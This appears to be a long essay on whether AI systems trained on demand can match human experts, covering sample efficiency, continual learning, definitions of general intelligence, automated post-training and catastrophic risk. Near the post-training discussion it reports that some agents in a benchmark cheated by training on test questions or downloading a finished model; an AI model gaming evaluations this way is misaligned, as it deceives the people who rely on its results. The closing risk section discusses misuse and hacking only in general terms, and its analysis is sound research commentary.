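A model can also rediscover what nobody told it. For example, an agent with a thermometer can find out that the incubator runs hot in warm weather. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested agents in simulated copies of real laboratories, where they had to choose experiments to find the cause of a problem. In the successful runs, 36% of the requests had no counterpart in the experts' solution, and most of these were extra checks that the agents had designed themselves. Three agents independently thought of the same small trial to determine whether the problem was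 a clot in the sample or a missing ingredient.

Training on demand can teach the AI local facts, as well as other people's unpublished failures if the company is willing to pay to repeat them. It may also teach tacit judgement, since people acquire that by trying things and seeing what happens, at least in fields where results are quick and clear. But a simulated laboratory contains only the quirks its builders knew about, so an AI trained in one might spend weeks in a real laboratory looking for a fault that an experienced technician would have recognized by smell.

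### Borrowing hands

A company can fill an AI's lack of bodily skill more directly than its other gaps, by employing someone who has that skill. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), AI agents acted as principal investigator, experimentalist and manager in a physics laboratory. People assembled the apparatus, described what it could do and set limits on voltage and power. The experimentalist agent could then operate the instruments through the computer that controlled them.

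Robots can do some of the manual work, but usually only the tasks they were built for. Olvera points out that experts have to recalibrate automated laboratories for each new procedure. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock while graduate students deal with breakdowns remotely. Robots that store and reuse what they learn would need less of this help. *LabApprentice* (2026) tries this with laboratory robots and lists several earlier systems that reused experience only in simulations or on tasks without laboratory instruments.

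A model that hires people to do physical work also gets some of their tacit and local knowledge. A good technician will mention that a sample looks cloudy, or that the incubator's odd behavior is normal. Someone who wants to do harm could do the same, if they can find skilled people willing to help.

Relying on experiments that people must run also reduces the model's advantage in speed and numbers. Ten technicians who each run one experiment a day will complete about 2,500 in a working year, whether one copy of the model proposes them or a thousand copies do. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model made 25,600 attempts at each of its problems. Running that many experiments for each problem would take those ten technicians about ten years.

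## Does it matter that it does not learn as people do?

Slow experiments would matter less if the model learned more from each one. A new technician might need three failed tests to find the fault in a sensor, while the model might need three thousand. People also apply what they learned in one job to the next, and they keep learning throughout their careers. An AI that can do none of these things looks like a poor substitute for an expert, however many fields it has trained in.

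### The student who practised too much

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guessed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

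This would help explain why a model can pass very hard tests and still make silly mistakes in practical work. Sutskever's example is a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second but brings back the first. He also suspects that test scores rise faster than general skill because developers draw on well-known tests when choosing training tasks.

Evolution may account for some of the human advantage in learning from little practice. Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, and human ancestors had needed good eyesight for hundreds of millions of years. But those ancestors did not need algebra or programming, and people learn these from little practice too. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, not just a better starting point.

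One possible part of the human advantage is a constant sense of how things are going. A teenager learning to drive knows immediately when a turn goes badly, and can drive after about ten hours. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a single score for all of them. A "value function", which estimates during an attempt whether it is going well, would give earlier feedback. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but he thinks models could learn the same things without it, just more slowly. If so, the medical company could make up for that part of the human advantage by paying for more practice. But more practice at programming contests would not make the first student like the second.

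### Counting the examples

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. By the age of about 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or roughly 150,000 times as much. This comparison is a bit unfair to the model, because its training text also covered law, medicine and programming, and because the child learned a lot from seeing and handling things as well as from words.

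Games allow a closer comparison, because the person and the AI are learning the same thing. A person who played Dota 2 for eight hours a day for ten years would have about 3.3 years of play. OpenAI Five had 45,000 years of play, about 13,500 times as much.

Better methods can greatly shrink such gaps. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict what will happen in a video game and uses the predictions to plan its moves. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 Atari games was higher than that of human testers, who had also practised for about two hours. An earlier well-known system needed about 500 times as much play to do comparably well. Atari games are simple, but the result shows that machine learning doesn't inherently require huge amounts of data.

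### Learning an unfamiliar game

A newer test comes closer to measuring what Sutskever's second student is good at. Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in its own shorthand. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning.

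Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives more recent scores from December:

| Model | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories, so part of what had looked like an inability to learn was forgetting.

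A leading model can learn a small, unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person when it has a good record of what it has just done. These results are evidence against the claim that models always need far more experience than people.

There are some reasons to be cautious about the ARC-AGI-3 results. The model had an enormous amount of pretraining before it played each game, which Chollet would count as an advantage. The test launched in March 2026, so developers also had time to train on similar games, as Sutskever suspects they do with popular tests. The games are also small and have fixed rules. On real work, Fable 5.1 failed to pick up Epoch AI's style for graphics, which a new designer could probably have learned in an afternoon.

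### Easy questions, asked more than once

People who understand something can usually still do it when the details change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

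The five best models got 96–98% of answers right on a single try. When they had to be right every time across a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%.

The drop seems to come from scattered mistakes on things the models can do. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The five models also got at least one right answer in every family, so there is little sign of whole kinds of question they can't answer. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A bored person answering 544 such questions would probably make some careless mistakes too.

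Scattered errors still add up in long jobs. If a job has 20 easy steps, each with a 97% chance of success, the model will complete them all only 54% of the time unless it catches its own mistakes. Other models were much less consistent than the top five. Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the gap between the share of families a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

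### Learning at work

Continual learning means improving from experience while in use, without losing earlier skills. People learn this way. For example, an employee who finds out on Monday that a supplier is always late still knows it on Friday.

AI systems have two main ways to imitate this. The first is to store lessons outside the weights, in notes, programs or a searchable record. Schwartz's BootLoops works this way. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the top paper prize in the 2026 ARC contest for a system that keeps a complete history of the model's inputs and actions, which the model can search with code. Such records are already useful for local facts like the late supplier. They are less suited to skills that people can't put into words, and they only help if the model finds the right note at the right moment.

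The second way is to keep updating the weights. A commercial example is the coding tool Cursor, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company trained the model on whether users accepted its suggestions. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion earns zero. A suggestion therefore raises the model's expected score only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor could release an updated model and collect the next batch of data within about two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them 28% more often.

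A system can learn from daily use, and paying customers have used one that does since 2025. But it learns one narrow skill from unusually quick feedback, and it handled more than 400 million requests a day. That is about 33 million every two hours, while a new colleague would get the idea after a few dozen rejected suggestions.

Updating the weights can also damage a model's existing skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on fixed examples, even when both taught the new task equally well. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, which helps preserve its old skills, but a very unfamiliar job may require a bigger change.

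In AI models, quick learning and lasting learning are still largely separate, whereas people seem to do both at once. A model can learn a puzzle game in a few dozen moves if the record of those moves stays in its context, but making that learning last means changing the model's weights, which usually takes far more experience.

### Hinton's reply

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks digital systems have an advantage that may outweigh all this. He made the argument in a 2023 lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence*. Every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student has to work out how to change their own connections. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits.

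Identical copies of a model can directly share what they learn. Suppose one copy reads virology papers and another reads contracts. Training on the papers would change a particular weight by +0.03, and training on the contracts would change it by −0.01. Both copies apply the average, +0.01, and do the same for every other weight. They remain identical, and each benefits somewhat from what the other read. Developers already train large models this way across thousands of chips. Patel's idea of pooling what copies learn in different jobs would extend this method to models at work, although copies that learn separately for a long time diverge and become harder to combine.

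A model can pass on far more information in one exchange than a person can in a sentence. A model with eight billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, can pass on 128 billion bits at once, about the amount in 1.3 billion sentences.

Hinton also suggests that the two kinds of learner are so different because they solve different problems. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds, so it has little experience to train each connection with. A language model has far fewer connections and far more data. On this view, a model isn't just a bad imitation of a brain.

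Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, pointed out a gap in this argument in his blog post *Mortal Komputation* (2023). Fast sharing doesn't help much if each copy learns far less than a person from each experience. If each copy learns almost nothing, ten thousand of them could share it perfectly and still know less than one attentive person. The size of a weight change is a poor measure of how much a copy learned. By Thinking Machines' estimate, an attempt that can only pass or fail provides about one bit of information, even if training adjusts billions of weights in response.

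### Five thousand years in six months

Whether Hinton or Huszár is right in a given field depends on three numbers. If a person needs *h* years to become an expert, a model needs *k* times as much experience, and *n* copies gather it in parallel, then the time required is

*T* = *k* × *h* / *n*

Suppose a person needs five years and the model needs 1,000 times as much experience. It needs 5,000 years of it, which 10,000 copies can gather in six months. The same 10,000 copies do much worse if each learns less:

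| Experience needed, compared with a person | Total | Time for 10,000 copies | Learn as fast as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 500 years | 18 days | 100 people |
| 1,000 times | 5,000 years | 6 months | 10 people |
| 13,500 times (the Dota 2 gap) | 67,500 years | 6.75 years | 0.7 people |
| 150,000 times (the language gap) | 750,000 years | 75 years | 0.07 people |

The last column quantifies Huszár's point. In the second row, the copies together learn as fast as ten people who can read each other's minds, which is impressive but not overwhelming for 10,000 workers. In the last two rows, a single person learns faster than all the copies combined.

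Once the model has the skill, the company can copy it as often as it likes, while every new human expert needs another five years of experience. A model that needed 5,000 years of experience, 1,000 times as much as a person, has used the same total as 1,000 human experts. At 1,000 copies it has therefore used as much experience per expert as people do, and that amount falls with every further copy.

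OpenAI Five shows that the trade can work in practice. It packed 45,000 years of play into about ten months, the equivalent of 54,000 copies playing at normal speed around the clock. That was possible because a game can run on any spare computer. If 10,000 copies had to learn at real companies, those companies would have to give them jobs, put up with six months of beginners' mistakes and agree to share what the copies learned. The medical company might not want its sensor design to improve a model that its competitors also use.

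### When more copies don't help

Sample efficiency matters most when there are too few examples to learn from. Suppose a dangerous type of sensor failure happens 50 times a year worldwide, and an engineer learns to recognise it after five cases. A model that needs 1,000 times as many would need 5,000, which would take a century to occur. Running more copies of the model wouldn't produce more failures. The same is true of major outbreaks, financial crises and anything peculiar to one company.

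Other experience has to be gained in order. A person who has run a five-year drug trial from start to finish knows which early decisions caused trouble in the fourth year. Ten thousand copies of the AI can't learn that by each watching the first six months.

Training has a sequence of its own, because each update to the weights starts from the result of the last one. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) found that the trade between more updates and more data approximately follows

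(*S* / *S*ₘᵢₙ − 1) × (*E* / *E*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

where *S* is the number of updates, *E* is the amount of experience, and *S*ₘᵢₙ and *E*ₘᵢₙ are the smallest amounts of each that could ever be enough. Suppose the minimums are 1,000 updates and 5,000 years. A run with 2,000 updates needs 10,000 years of experience. Cutting it to 1,100 updates raises the requirement to 55,000 years, and no number of copies will get it below 1,000. In the experiments, harder tasks could make use of more parallel data, up to millions of examples per update in Dota 2, so this limit may not be very tight for complicated professions.

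Finally, a field can change before the copies have caught up. Suppose fraudsters switch to a new trick after every 1,000 attempts. An investigator who recognises a trick after five cases will stop most of the attempts. By the time a model has retrained on the 5,000 cases it needs, the fraudsters will have moved on to other tricks.

A model can keep up with changes that someone has written down, because it can read a new regulation as easily as a lawyer can. It might also spot a new trick from a few cases in its input, much as Astra worked out the rules of a game. This kind of work therefore depends on the ability to learn from the input, which training on demand can't easily replace.

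### Is learning becoming more efficient?

If models are coming to need less experience, these limits will loosen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published data that might seem to bear on this. He proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress, and he released OpenAI's record of it going back to GPT-3.5.

Loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". One takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave "chocolate" after the first three words, then averages such results over many words. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

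OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). When loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability a model assigns to the right next token rises from about 37% to 47%.

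Most of the improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

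But a falling loss doesn't show that models learn more from each example. Loss also falls when developers use more data, more computing power or a bigger network, and OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against the computing used. Measuring sample efficiency would require plotting loss against the amount of training text.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, suggests that the sudden drop happened because OpenAI fixed problems that had hampered its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. Some of that research may well have improved sample efficiency. Bigger models could have helped too, since *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that larger networks reach a given loss with less data. But nobody outside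 OpenAI can tell how much each factor contributed.

The measurement could also be slightly off. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on little text and changed how its models divide text into tokens over time.

Loss also misses most of what post-training does. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out more generally that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that reasoning models with published weights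 would still improve about half as fast as they do now if their loss stayed the same. Conversely, Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of capability show no sudden change to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

Tests that limit practice are more informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions. That would fit Sutskever's picture of a student who improves mainly at what it practises.

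Results from the ARC contest suggest the opposite. Its older test, ARC-AGI-2, uses visual puzzles that the system hasn't seen before. Faisal reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A tiny model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public version. Contestants had spent years designing systems for this kind of puzzle, so the scores partly reflect what the contestants themselves had learned.

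Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. If AI systems help discover a way of learning that needs a hundredth of the data, the model that needed 5,000 examples of sensor failure will need 50, which is one year's worth.

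## Would such a system be generally intelligent after all?

A model that could learn a new field from a handful of cases would look a lot like a generally intelligent one. This is a problem for the argument's last premise, that a system can outdo people without general intelligence. If developers can train the system in any field, it seems to have the breadth that people usually mean by "general". But if they can train it only in some fields, it can't master every field on demand, and people may keep their advantage in the rest.

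The difference between a general learner and general intelligence offers a way out of this dilemma, because the medical company's model could be expert in fifty fields and still be useless in a fifty-first until somebody trained it. But somebody has to realise that the company needs the fifty-first field and prepare the training, and whether the premise holds depends largely on who does that.

### Are people general?

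The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a December 2025 public argument between LeCun and Demis Hassabis about general intelligence. LeCun said on a podcast that people only think they are generally intelligent. His example was chess, which people play badly because the brain lacks the speed and memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

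Goldfeder and colleagues explain that universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody thinks people have that. Hassabis defended only the ability to learn anything computable given unlimited resources, and he accepted that any real system has to specialise to some degree.

That condition makes this a weak defence. An old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any learning program, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. Hassabis made a better point, that people invented chess. Their brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet they went on to produce science and the Boeing 747. *General intelligence*, an online article, similarly argues that people aren't perfectly general, because they find walking easier than calculus, although calculus is objectively the simpler task. But it adds that people, unlike chimpanzees,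 worked out special relativity despite having no instinct for it.

People can be far from universal and still handle many more kinds of problem than any other animal, so "general" is a matter of degree, like "tall". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the word matters because it sets the goal of a field, and that calling people general encourages developers to imitate people. That is a reason to choose a different goal, but it isn't evidence of what a particular system can do.

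### Is current AI already general?

Even people who agree that humans are general disagree about AI. In January 2026, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). A few weeks later, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment in *Nature* that language models already had it.

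Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson explains in an article for their university that they don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of thinking, because no individual person is perfect or knows everything. They describe three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad medals, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They said models had reached the first two. The proofs of autumn 2026 arguably reach the third, at least in mathematics, though they are better evidence of depth in one field than of breadth across many.

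They also reply to the objection that models learn inefficiently. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes their answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but if both masters had to learn an unfamiliar game next month, most people would bet on the faster learner. A system trained on demand has to keep learning new skills, so how it learned its old ones still matters.

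Philosophers who commented on the post had other objections. Tim Maudlin, like Chollet, used a lookup table to argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. Kenny Easwaran pointed out that Chen and colleagues assume that humans are general, which LeCun denies.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues set a different standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, and they weight ten abilities equally in the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

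They warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but had no lasting memory would have a kind of amnesia. They also warn about "capability contortions", where a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model can seem to remember things because its input includes a long record of its work. The puzzle-game results may be an example, because GPT-6 Astra scored far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

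The score has little to do with training on demand. GPT-5 already has nine of the ten points for general knowledge, so teaching it fifty professions could add at most one point there. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure what one educated person can do and leave out the combined expertise of many. They also list kinds of powerful AI that could arrive before AGI as they define it. A system could therefore beat every team of specialists and still fail their test, and by their definition the last premise of the argument could well be true.

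*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares six approaches to defining AGI by applying them to one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim was true under the approach based on performance and false under three others. The fifth approach required evidence about how much human labour AI had replaced, and the sixth didn't give a yes or no answer. The approaches measure different things, so better evidence about the systems wouldn't necessarily lead them to the same answer.

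### Two pictures of an AI

People who argue about whether an AI could master every field may be picturing different machines. One is a model that developers have trained for a list of tasks. If a company asks it for a contract in Finnish and Finnish isn't on the list, it writes bad Finnish. The other is a system that detects that its Finnish is bad and tries to fix the problem, perhaps by finding a translation program, hiring a translator or training another model.

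The second kind of system doesn't need to be good at everything itself. Building a laundry-folding robot has much in common with building a model that drafts contracts, even though the two tasks have almost nothing in common. Both projects require someone to work out what good performance looks like, find examples, try something and see why it failed.

Such a system can train a new specialist when it needs one, so it seems natural to call it general even if every specialist it uses is narrow. A fixed collection of fifty specialists would be much less general, although the two might do exactly the same work on most days.

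### Four jobs that people now do

Suppose a hospital reports that the company's virus detectors give false alarms every afternoon. A scanner in the next room is causing radio interference, which none of the company's fifty specialisms covers. Someone has to decide that the false alarms are worth fixing, notice which skill is missing, design the training for it, and combine the new skill with chip design to produce a better detector.

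With invented but plausible numbers, people might take 30 days to notice the missing skill, 60 to write exercises and graders, and 10 to combine the results. The training itself takes 14. If the AI can notice the gap in one day, design the training in two and combine the results in one, the total falls as it takes over each job:

| Jobs the AI does | Days to a working fix |
|---|---|
| None | 114 |
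| Noticing | 85 |
| Noticing and designing | 27 |
| Noticing, designing and combining | 18 |

In the first row, the staff's work takes up 100 of the 114 days. In the last row, computing takes up 14 of the 18 days. The company could fix many such problems at once by buying more computing power.

#### Noticing

Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a system that does part of this. An AI agent attempts a set of tasks, and a language model compares the failed attempts with the successful ones. For each skill, it calculates

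gap = error rate in failed attempts − error rate in successful attempts

where the error rate is the share of attempts needing the skill in which the agent didn't use it. Suppose a customer-service agent doesn't find the right customer record in 45% of its failures but only 10% of its successes. The gap is 35 percentage points, so this skill is probably worth training. The system keeps skills with a gap of at least 20 points that are missing in at least 10% of all failures. One pass takes about five minutes.

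The method needs a way to identify failed attempts. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (2026) removes part of that requirement. Its agent answers questions about data using a fixed set of operations. When it detects that a question needs an operation it lacks, it writes that operation twice, independently, and accepts it only if both versions give the same result for every record. This works for exact calculations, but it wouldn't show the medical company that its detectors were reacting to a scanner.

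Working out what one doesn't know is also hard to test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties. One is metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own thinking. They report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, learning, attention and social cognition. A system would need metacognition and learning most to find and fill the gaps in its own expertise.

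#### Designing the training

After finding the missing skills, Kang and colleagues' system writes a practice environment with an automatic check for each one and trains an adapter in it. This raised an open model's score from 32.9% to 48.2% on a customer-service test and from 26% to 41% on a programming test. On the customer-service test, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 10.4 points with less than a quarter as many practice attempts, evidently because it targeted the missing skills.

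A harder test has an agent do more of the developer's job. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent gets a small base model, a benchmark to improve on and ten hours on one chip. It has to find the data, choose the method and run the training. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports more recent results for one of the base models, which averaged 4.5% over seven benchmarks before further training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 36.5%, while the version trained by the model's own developers scored 44.8%.

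So the agent achieved about 79% of the developers' improvement. It did better than the developers at using software tools (93.5% against 84%) and much worse at creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%). The comparison slightly favors the agent, because agents in this test can train for one benchmark at a time, while the developers needed one model that could do everything.

Agents still struggle with the parts of the job that need judgement. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites a finding by Lim and colleagues that agents can repair their code and keep rerunning the training, but rarely change their first strategy when the results are bad. *AutoTrainess* (2026) got better results by giving agents reusable instructions drawn from human experience of training models, so people had still done some of the designing. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a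 finished model instead of making one. If the medical company let its AI both write and mark the exercises, the company would need another way to check whether the detectors worked.

#### Combining the results

Kang and colleagues also trained a network that chooses among the new adapters as the agent works. It chose from two to four adapters, all for skills within one kind of job, and the researchers had decided in advance how to join them.

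Fixing the false alarms requires a looser combination of expertise. A metal shield would block the interference but might make the detector too heavy for the contract, and a different chip might need a new supplier. The system has to recognize that solving a radio problem now involves contracts. Ngo expected this kind of coordination to require a broad understanding of the world, and the tests of automated training don't measure it.

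#### Setting the aim

People still choose the aim in nearly all this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the agent receives the base model, the benchmark, the scoring method and the budget. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) chooses a little more for itself. It does simulated household tasks, then reviews its record, picks a failure to fix, changes its own weights and tests itself against its earlier version. But people decided that it should do household tasks and what counted as finishing one.

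Choosing a step is different from choosing a purpose. An AI that decides to learn about radio interference because the company wants reliable detectors has chosen only a step. If it decided that the company should stop making detectors and make scanners instead, it would be choosing something closer to a purpose.

Chen and colleagues don't think a system needs goals of its own to be generally intelligent. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions without needing projects of its own. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objected that a generally intelligent system should form new goals in response to new situations. The objection is convincing for the steps toward a goal, because a system that can't set itself new ones will get stuck when its instructions run out. It is less convincing for the system's overall purpose, since an engineer who fixes whatever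 the boss asks for isn't less intelligent than one who starts a company. Letting the system choose its own purpose wouldn't make it solve problems any sooner, but it would change which problems it solves, and that matters more for safety than for intelligence.

### What depends on the answer

If the AI does the first three jobs well in any field people care about, it could count as generally intelligent even though each new specialist needed training made for the problem. People also read textbooks and take courses, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging a whole system, including its tools and any other models it calls on. Judged that way, the company's system would solve new kinds of problems without anyone preparing it for them. That is general intelligence in the sense used here, so the last premise would be false.

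If people keep those jobs, the premise is true of the AI alone, but the staff who train it are supplying the general intelligence.

In a possible middle case, the system is a narrow expert in making experts. Designing training might be a skill that developers can train like any other, and *RSI-Prime* and the *RSI-Dojo* work both train agents on records of earlier training experiments. Such a system could produce experts in new fields for the company without understanding much else. But nobody has shown that the skill carries over to fields where no one has supplied a benchmark.

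Disagreements about whether people are "really" general, or whether a set of specialists counts as one mind, are mostly about words. LeCun and Hassabis could watch the same system fix the detectors in 18 days and disagree only about what to call it. But whether the AI can take over the first three jobs is a question of fact. If people have to keep those jobs, progress into new fields will slow whenever the training staff are busy, and stop if they leave.

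Researchers could test this directly by giving a system a real problem from an unfamiliar field, with no benchmark and no staff to help, and counting the days until it had a solution that experts in the field would accept.

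## How does this change the risk of catastrophe?

A system that needs staff to prepare it for each new field would fail that test but could still be dangerous. Someone who wants to cause a disaster only has to be good enough at a few things that most people can't do, and doesn't have to outdo humanity or even the best expert. The argument's modest first premise, that developers can train a system to expert level in a field they choose, may therefore matter more for catastrophic risk than its claims that a system could do what no team can.

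### Expertise in one dangerous field

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that AI can be dangerous with only narrow expertise. An expert with bad intentions could develop a new biological weapon using a model with powerful biological abilities but no general intelligence, and large cyberattacks wouldn't require general intelligence either. Because AI progress has been very uneven, the essay predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

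This answers people who dismiss catastrophic risk because they think AGI is far away or badly defined. Some sceptics about AGI already accept that AI can cause harm without being AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this point in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, where he calls the question of whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos is AGI a red herring.

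The essay's biological example depends on an expert who supplies what the model lacks, such as practical skill and a sense of which results to trust. There are few such experts, and very few of them want to hurt anyone. A model with expertise in many fields could also help the far larger number of people who lack most of the necessary skills. Breadth could therefore greatly increase the number of people able to cause a disaster, though it isn't necessary for one.

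### A project that needs five skills

Suppose a group is planning a harmful project that needs five different skills, and the project fails if any one of them fails. If the chances are independent, the group's overall chance of success is the product of the five:

| Chance of success in each skill | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 60% in all five | 8% |
| 90% in all five | 59% |
| 60% in four, 20% in a physical one | 3% |
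| 90% in four, 20% in a physical one | 13% |
| 100% in four, 20% in a physical one | 20% |

Raising all five skills from 60% to 90% makes the whole project more than seven times as likely to succeed, even though each skill becomes only one and a half times as reliable. This is why broad expertise could be so dangerous. A specialist model that improved just one of the skills by the same amount would raise the project's chance of success only from 8% to 12%.

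The last three rows show how much one remaining bottleneck can limit the risk. If AI can't help with the physical skill, even perfect help with the other four leaves the group with a 20% chance of success. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without language models suggests that such bottlenecks are real, though its results were too uncertain to show how long they will last. Making the physical step harder may therefore be the best defence. If suppliers and inspectors could reduce the chance of completing it from 20% to 5%, the overall chance of success in the fourth row would fall from 13% to about 3%.

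A 13% chance of success for each group isn't very reassuring if many groups try. With 20 independent groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. If each group's chance is only 3%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 46%.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true in real projects. If one weakness, such as a careless leader, causes every failure, a group that is 60% reliable at each step might succeed 60% of the time overall. Better skills would then raise its chance to 90%, a much smaller improvement than from 8% to 59%. Groups can also retry some steps. If each failure were harmless and nobody noticed, five attempts at the physical step would raise its chance of success from 20% to 67%. But the table also leaves out the risk that five good pieces of work don't fit together.

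### Hacking

Hacking often has no physical step, so the more worrying second row may be closer to the truth. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt to break into a test system worked.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure important software. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

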